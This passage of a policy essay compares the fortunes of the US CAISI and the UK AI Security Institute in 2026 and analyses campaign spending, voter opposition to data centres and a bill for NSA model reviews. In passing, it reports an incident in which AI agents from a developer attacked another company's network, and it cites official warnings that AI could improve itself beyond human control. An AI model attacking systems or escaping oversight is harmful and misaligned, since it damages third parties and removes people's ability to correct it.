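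Terry Moe would look in such a bill for limits that opponents had requested. The House bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire looks like one. However, Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it, saying that the right number was not yet clear. Without evidence that an opponent asked for the cap, it could just as well be ordinary caution about federal hiring. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over in January 2027.

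### AISI under three prime ministers

Labour defeated Rishi Sunak's government in July 2024 and kept the British institute. Keir Starmer's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he called its staff "scientists" who were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He listed their subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control.

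Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 ministers had still not introduced a bill, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece arguing that AISI should become the regulator. The delay disappointed supporters of regulation, but it may have made AISI's work easier, because developers had less reason to treat its testers as future enforcers.

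AISI also changed directors, but without CAISI's long vacancy. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025 and was still in charge that December. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026. Jade Leung connected the institute with Downing Street throughout, as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

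The institute also kept publishing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced a public survey of what the most advanced models can do. In February 2026 AISI announced grants to 60 AI alignment projects from a £27 million fund that includes money from outside partners. That fund alone is more than three times CAISI's annual appropriation.

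Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that his government announced another £120 million for AISI in October, and connects the decision with growing concern about such incidents. AISI's budget was about £66 million a year. Spending the new money evenly over three years would raise it by 60 per cent, to about £106 million a year.

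At the end of November, AISI told Burnham in a letter that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. It thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times, which quotes the letter, AISI said that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence suggested they would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also said it was "highly uncertain" about its main conclusion, that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

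Some of its evidence came from tests. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and later that it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, the length grows by a factor of about 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3 if it doubles every five.

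Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on 30 November. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI the same day, with Burnham as chair. It also gave AISI two new tasks, publishing proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting and offering its expertise to other governments.

AISI still depends on ministers' goodwill, and this time they wanted people to read its warning. The letter supported a policy that Burnham was about to announce, so its publication is weak evidence that AISI could publish something he disliked.

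Parliament has been less satisfied with the arrangements around the institute. After the Hugging Face attack, a committee asked the government, in a letter published on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The committee was also concerned that Matt Clifford, one of the institute's founders, had accepted a global lobbying role. A founder who leaves government may lose interest in the institute, and he can also take his knowledge of officials and their plans to someone with business before them.

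### The two institutes on four measures

The table gives each institute's position by the end of November 2026, with the dates of the main changes.

| Measure | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Continues under its third name (October 2026) | Continues under its second name (February 2025) |
| Money and staff | About $15 million in 2026; no permanent head since July 2026 | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026; more than three times CAISI's staff |
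| Original task | Testing continues; publication stopped in June 2026 | Testing and publication continue; work on bias ended in February 2025 |
| Influence | Little effect on the Mythos and Fable decisions (mid-2026) | Found weaknesses that developers listed in their own reports (mid-2026); briefed the prime minister (November 2026) |

Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. Most of the disagreement comes from whether the loan is counted in CAISI's funding.

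The evidence on influence is harder to interpret. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But developers choose what to include in these reports, and CAISI may have told them about weaknesses privately. The comparison shows that AISI's work is more visible, but it probably understates how much CAISI does.

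### Why the institutes diverged

Labour had already kept AISI for two years when de Zoete, a founder, returned to become its director, so his return doesn't explain the institute's survival. He may have helped to win the £120 million two months later, but the summer's incidents would have made that request easier for anyone. Leung is a better example of continuity, because she stayed from the institute's first weeks through two changes of prime minister.

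A Labour government gave de Zoete the job even though he had advised a Conservative prime minister. In Washington, Burns's past employment at Anthropic seems to have been enough for him to lose his job. The new American administration saw CAISI as the project of one party or one company, while the new British government did not see AISI that way.

Money and staff explain some of the difference in output, because a larger team can test more models and find more flaws. AISI had far more money than CAISI from the start, so later events can't fully explain the gap. But CAISI had excellent researchers too, and the White House would have been free to ignore or silence them even if their budget had been ten times as large.

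Perhaps AISI survived because the security agencies had become its clientele, an organised group that gains from its work and defends it. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its interim director came from GCHQ, and Kyle presented the new name as a matter of national security. Intelligence officials can argue for a budget in private, and few ministers want to overrule them on biological weapons. This makes the explanation plausible, but the public evidence shows only that these agencies benefit from AISI, not that they defended it when ministers were deciding what to cut.

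The American case also suggests that such a clientele can be dangerous. Security officials in Washington care a great deal about AI, and the President put one of them in charge of his new task force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy. Security agencies may value an institute's testers but see no need for its public reports. Their support would then protect the staff but end much of the public benefit.

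The difference between parliamentary and presidential government explains less than one might expect. A British prime minister with a majority meets fewer obstacles than an American president, so Starmer or Burnham could easily have closed AISI, but a prime minister who supports it can also act quickly. Burnham's government announced the £120 million four days before its Budget and could count on the Commons to approve it, whereas Trump's request for CAISI was still before Congress in November. The British system therefore makes the prime minister's opinion of AISI more important, but no more likely to be favourable.

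Where the developers are based probably matters more. Most of the companies that AISI tests are American, so a British minister who supports strict testing puts few British jobs at risk and gains some standing abroad. But Britain has little control over foreign companies, as Anthropic showed by releasing Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

The United States government can stop a model's release. Once the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, a decision about one model could cost a company billions, and people with access to the President fought over it, but CAISI had no vote. Using federal power over developers may therefore have reduced the influence of the government's own testers, because the questions they studied became too important for senior officials to leave to them. British ministers cannot block an American model worldwide. Technical knowledge is one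 of their few advantages, so they have more reason to look after the people who supply it.

Three British prime ministers in a row wanted a public testing institute, while the second American administration wanted the tests but not the publicity. This simpler explanation may account for much of the divergence. If so, AISI has been luckier than CAISI but is not necessarily safer. Its legal position is just as weak, and a fourth prime minister could treat it as Trump has treated CAISI.

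### Predictions that failed

James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that British ministers tend to close their predecessors' agencies, especially when the media are paying attention. AISI received plenty of attention and went through a change of governing party and then of prime minister, yet it grew. The prediction failed here, though one exception does not disprove a tendency across many agencies. Kyle may also have found a less disruptive way to make his mark, since renaming an institute attracts publicity and leaves the staff at work.

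James Q. Wilson's theory suggests that neglect would be the main danger for an institute that only does voluntary testing. Neither institute has been neglected much. CAISI's troubles came from a White House that cared who ran the institute and what it published, while also requesting more money for it. AISI's budget rose. However, public concern about AI was high for much of 2026. Neglect would be more likely after a few years without incidents, with a finance ministry looking for savings, and the prediction has not yet been tested under those conditions.

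The related expectation that developers would not fight a purely voluntary institute has proved more accurate. OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more support, and developers let both institutes test their models for most of the period. Some critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that officials will soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. That would be a form of capture, but the visible pressure so far has come from the President's staff. Because theories of capture concentrate on the regulated companies, people who rely on them can miss a government taking over its own agency for other reasons.

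Anthony Downs expected institutions to become more active after an incident. AISI did, but CAISI published nothing new after the Hugging Face attack, even though Congress was asking for its reports. The American government did respond to the year's incidents, with a new task force and a voluntary agreement with developers. Downs's theory correctly predicted this burst of activity, but not that most of it would happen outside CAISI, which an earlier burst had created.

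The halt to publication is the hardest result for Daniel Carpenter's theory to explain. CAISI had a reputation for expertise, support from both parties in Congress and the backing of a leading developer. Under the theory, such varied support should protect an agency. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing anyway, though this raised some awkward questions. Carpenter's defenders could reply that the successful agencies he studied took many years to build their reputations, and that CAISI was less than three years old. They could add that its budget request went up, so its reputation may have protected its existence but not its freedom to publish.

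Moe's expectation that a new president would redirect an unprotected agency fits CAISI best. It fits AISI less well, because Labour changed little besides the name and the work on bias. His theory allows for such continuity if the new government shares the old one's priorities. Britain has not yet had a prime minister who disagreed with Sunak about the value of testing AI, so AISI's ability to resist one is untested.

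## Whether organised money and voters have changed the kind of politics

In 2023 hardly anyone had organised for or against government oversight of AI. In the American congressional elections of November 2026, two networks of political committees spent more than $110 million on the issue, and voters in dozens of places restricted data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on.

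Compulsory oversight of developers fitted entrepreneurial politics when California debated SB 1047 in 2024. It has since moved to interest-group politics if both sides now have money and a concentrated stake, or towards majoritarian politics if the argument is now mainly among voters about what government should do. The evidence is American, so it matters more for CAISI than for AISI.

### Two campaign networks

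Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the model to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund in 2024 to reward its allies and punish critics. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each.

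Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action in late 2025 to oppose it, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. The nonprofit campaigns for stricter rules and supports its own political committees. The table compares the two networks, using figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

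| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates would have won anyway, its money changed at most one result in its favour.

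The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who wrote New York's AI law as a state legislator and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leicht points out in *The Flood*, an essay on AI money in politics, that the winner had been the presumptive nominee from the start, so the spending on both sides may have made little difference.

Both groups then mostly stayed out of the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there supporting a Republican senator, who lost even though President Trump had won the state by 18 points.

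Campaign money can also buy access to winning candidates, which may be enough for a group that mainly wants to stop bills. But it does not guarantee that they will agree with the group. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

### Developers on both sides

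Anthropic is the main reason to think that oversight has moved to interest-group politics. It announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing by independent auditors and government power to block the release of dangerous models, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Some competitors argue that stricter rules would slow American developers and help China.

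The division exists within companies as well as between them. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. Companies' positions can also change. Mehlman and Perault (2024) recall in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft's president both spoke favourably of a new federal agency for AI.

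Anthropic's critics say the company wants regulation to hinder its competitors. If so, the benefit would be concentrated, and Anthropic would be a bootlegger in Bruce Yandle's sense. Amodei and Anthropic reply that their concern about safety is sincere, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

Both could be true. The rules that Amodei supports would apply to Anthropic too, and in the earlier example of a model earning $10 billion a year, a 30-day review cost its developer between $75 million and $820 million. Anthropic would need to gain a lot from its rivals' difficulties to make up for that. It might, if it already does most of what a law would require and they don't. A proposal from Anthropic that exempted its own kind of model, or burdened other developers' models more heavily, would be better evidence that it is acting as a bootlegger.

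*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, the Princeton text, classifies politics by whether each side has organised effectively, and by that test this is already a conflict between groups. The case is weaker on Wilson's definition, because most of the people Public First speaks for still have a tiny and uncertain stake in any one rule. Since the network mobilises support on their behalf, this is entrepreneurial politics, although the network is unusually rich for an entrepreneur.

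### Donors as a clientele

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic. Adding only Anthropic's second gift, of $20 million in July, would make its share 40 per cent of $100 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts the share at half, but it seems to include the July gift in Anthropic's $40 million and not in the group's $80 million.

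Anthropic says that neither gift can be used to influence an election. Other donors had given over $60 million by the end of June, so Public First could have paid for almost all of its campaign spending without Anthropic's money. But the restriction matters less than it seems to, because a gift for policy work frees other donations for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a linked super PAC, and several Anthropic employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

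More such money is probably coming. Leicht expects many employees of frontier developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them care about AI safety. There would be more donors, but their wealth would still come from a few companies, so a fall in AI share prices would shrink the advocates' budgets all at once.

The environmental groups that defended the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s had a broader base of support. A million members giving $40 each would replace Anthropic's $40 million. They would also vote, and they would be unlikely to all leave in the same year.

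A clientele must be willing, as well as able, to defend the agency. Leicht describes how prominent safety groups rejected Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act because it would have overridden many state AI laws, even though it would also have strengthened and funded CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected with Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the draft's safety provisions.

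Leicht admits he liked the draft, and he doubts it could have passed anyway. The groups also had a reasonable argument, since some state laws already bind developers and CAISI cannot. But they were allied with child safety groups and labour unions, and most of these allies would never have traded state laws for a stronger federal testing body. The groups support CAISI when they have to give up little for it, as in the campaign for NIST's AI budget, but they put state laws first when they had to choose.

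Few people outside CAISI would lose income if it closed, whereas the university researchers who defended the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research had grants at stake.

### What voters objected to

In October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

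The same poll seems to show that AI decided many votes. In it, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as covering both AI and data centres, which could change what the answers mean.

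An August survey of 1,000 adults helps to separate opposition to data centres from distrust of AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by the researchers who conducted the survey, reports that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity or water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

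The people who live near a data centre bear a concentrated cost, like the neighbourhood destroyed by a highway in Wilson's early example, and the companies they face have a concentrated gain. Residents know what they stand to lose, so they can organise. This is interest-group politics, and it explains why the issue produced so many local ballot measures. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures the researchers counted.

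Catastrophic risk does not fall on a particular group of neighbours, as a data centre's noise does. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may never have heard of CAISI, and moving the building to another state would satisfy them. Such a vote does not give legislators a reason to defend CAISI, which it would have to do to matter in Barry Weingast's model.

The election was not mainly about AI either. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit polls as showing that the vote was a referendum on Trump, with the economy hurting his party. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But this is a correlation, and people angry with the government may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

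Compulsory oversight would still not be majoritarian, because its costs would fall on a few developers, but voters' concern makes those developers' opposition less effective. NDTV Profit's syndicated report quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who expected members of Congress to fear voters much more than the industry's spending.

### The 2026 incidents as crises

Wilson's policy entrepreneur needs a scandal or a crisis, and there were several in 2026. The clearest was the Hugging Face break-in in July, because a well-known developer's agents had attacked another company. Legislators could now cite a real case of an AI system doing something harmful that nobody wanted, rather than asking colleagues to imagine one.

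It was also an unusually good argument for federal testing. Most objections to data centres concern land, water and electricity, which local governments can deal with. A town council can do nothing about an agent that attacks a computer network, but CAISI and AISI already test whether models are capable of such attacks.

But the break-in cannot explain how the advocates organised, because Public First Action had raised its $80 million before July, including $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organisers attributed the June donations to anger at the industry's campaign spending. General Motors similarly helped Ralph Nader when it hired detectives to investigate him. In each case, the industry's attack on one critic brought its opponents more support than they had gained on their own.

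The influence of the incidents is more visible in what legislators proposed afterwards. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced a bill for compulsory reviews on 18 September, two months after the break-in. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, by assessing the causes and informing Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators without power over budgets or bills, but this one could give CAISI an audience for its findings after an accident.

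No single person has done for AI what Nader did for cars. Amodei gives the clearest warnings from inside the industry, but unlike Nader, he runs one of the companies that the rules would cover, so opponents can question his motives. A law may still come. President Johnson signed the car safety law ten months after Nader's book came out, and ten months after the Hugging Face break-in would be May 2027.

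### Mandatory review by the National Security Agency

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced their American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA, the intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting secret government systems, access to a covered model before its first release and again after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could get another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

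This would be entrepreneurial politics on any reading of Wilson's table. For the $10 billion model in the example, a 60-day delay would defer about $1.6 billion in revenue. The cost would be smaller for a developer that already gives the government early access, since Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary period of up to 30 days.

The bill does not name CAISI in MeriTalk's account, but it would affect CAISI by giving the reviews to the NSA. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which are mostly what CAISI tests for. A developer that has just handed a model to the NSA has little reason to volunteer it to CAISI for a second examination of the same dangers. CAISI could then lose much of its work without anyone closing it or cutting its budget.

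CAISI might keep the work that the bill leaves out. A review of whether a model can help someone make a weapon does not necessarily show whether people can keep control of the model. The Commerce Department might also ask CAISI to write the technical parts of the regulations, because CAISI has the experts. CAISI would then decide what the NSA had to look for, and could have more influence than its present tests give it.

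The arrangement would also protect CAISI from some hostility. Developers angry about a delayed release would direct their lobbying at the NSA, a much larger agency with powerful supporters on the defence and intelligence committees. CAISI would remain a small advisory body with few enemies, but others would also have less reason to defend it, which would make neglect a greater danger.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a reason to use officials with clearances, but it does not settle which agency they should work for. The public would probably learn less from the NSA, whose work is mostly secret, than it learned from CAISI's reports before the administration stopped them. Secrecy would also make capture harder to detect, because outsiders could not tell whether the agency had withdrawn a recommendation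 for good reasons or because a developer complained.

The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The new Congress should be friendlier, with Democrats holding at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. But the Senate needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. An industry can therefore block a bill that most voters support if it persuades 41 senators. A spokesman for Leading the Future reminded reporters of the 60-vote rule after the election. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

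### Party lines

Mehlman and Perault observed in 2024 that AI divided people who trusted government to write good rules from people who did not, and that both parties included people on each side. That matters for an institute because the abolition studies found that agencies were at greater risk of being abolished when the party that created them was out of power. If voters come to see AI testing as a Democratic project, each Republican victory will put it at risk.

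Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how the early agreement came about. They surveyed legislators in 44 American states in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of. Agreement was easier while proposals were mild and neither party was clearly identified with the issue. It became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators proposed stronger rules.

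Their evidence is limited, because only 129 legislators replied, about 2 per cent of those invited, and the case studies cover only bills that became law, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it was. But their explanation fits the federal bills of 2026. The House Science Committee approved a voluntary role for CAISI with no votes against. Meanwhile, Trahan was considering whether to advance a tougher version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, without her Republican co-author, Obernolte.

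Jacobson and colleagues also describe "subsystem shopping", in which supporters attach a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement. Giving model reviews to the NSA looks like an example. A Republican who dislikes business regulation may still accept a national security check, and Lawler's sponsorship suggests that at least one does. The choice of agency may make a compulsory review politically possible, even if it makes the process less open.

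Money and campaign messages, however, push towards a party divide, which is growing faster among politicians than among voters. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election, mainly to Republicans, and many Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. But ordinary Republicans have not followed their party's donors. In the August survey, 52 per cent of them opposed local data centres, compared with 76 per cent of Democrats. Public First backs candidates from both parties, although UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that it had more success with Democrats.

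### If attention fades

If Anthony Downs's cycle holds, the public will lose interest once the incidents stop or the cost of new rules becomes clear. Data centres may delay this, because households near them are reminded of the issue by every monthly electricity bill. According to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, opposition to data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early 2026 and the summer. But attention to electricity prices could stay high for years while attention to dangerous capabilities falls.

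The safety groups are betting that it won't fall. Leicht thinks they rejected Trahan and Obernolte's draft partly because they expected growing public concern to bring them a better law later. Suppose the draft was worth 50 units to them, a later law would be worth 100, and passing the draft would have ruled out the later law. Giving up the draft makes sense only if

100p > 50,

where p is the chance of getting the later law. They need to be more than 50 per cent confident. Leicht's doubt that the draft could have passed does not change this threshold, because a draft that failed would have left them free to try again. Democratic victories raised p, but the 60-vote rule and the veto keep it well below what the polls alone would suggest.

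A loss of voter interest would also affect the two campaign networks unequally. Developers would still face the cost of any proposed rule, and Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Public First's donors would have to keep funding a cause that no longer brought in votes, and they would lose nothing themselves if they stopped.
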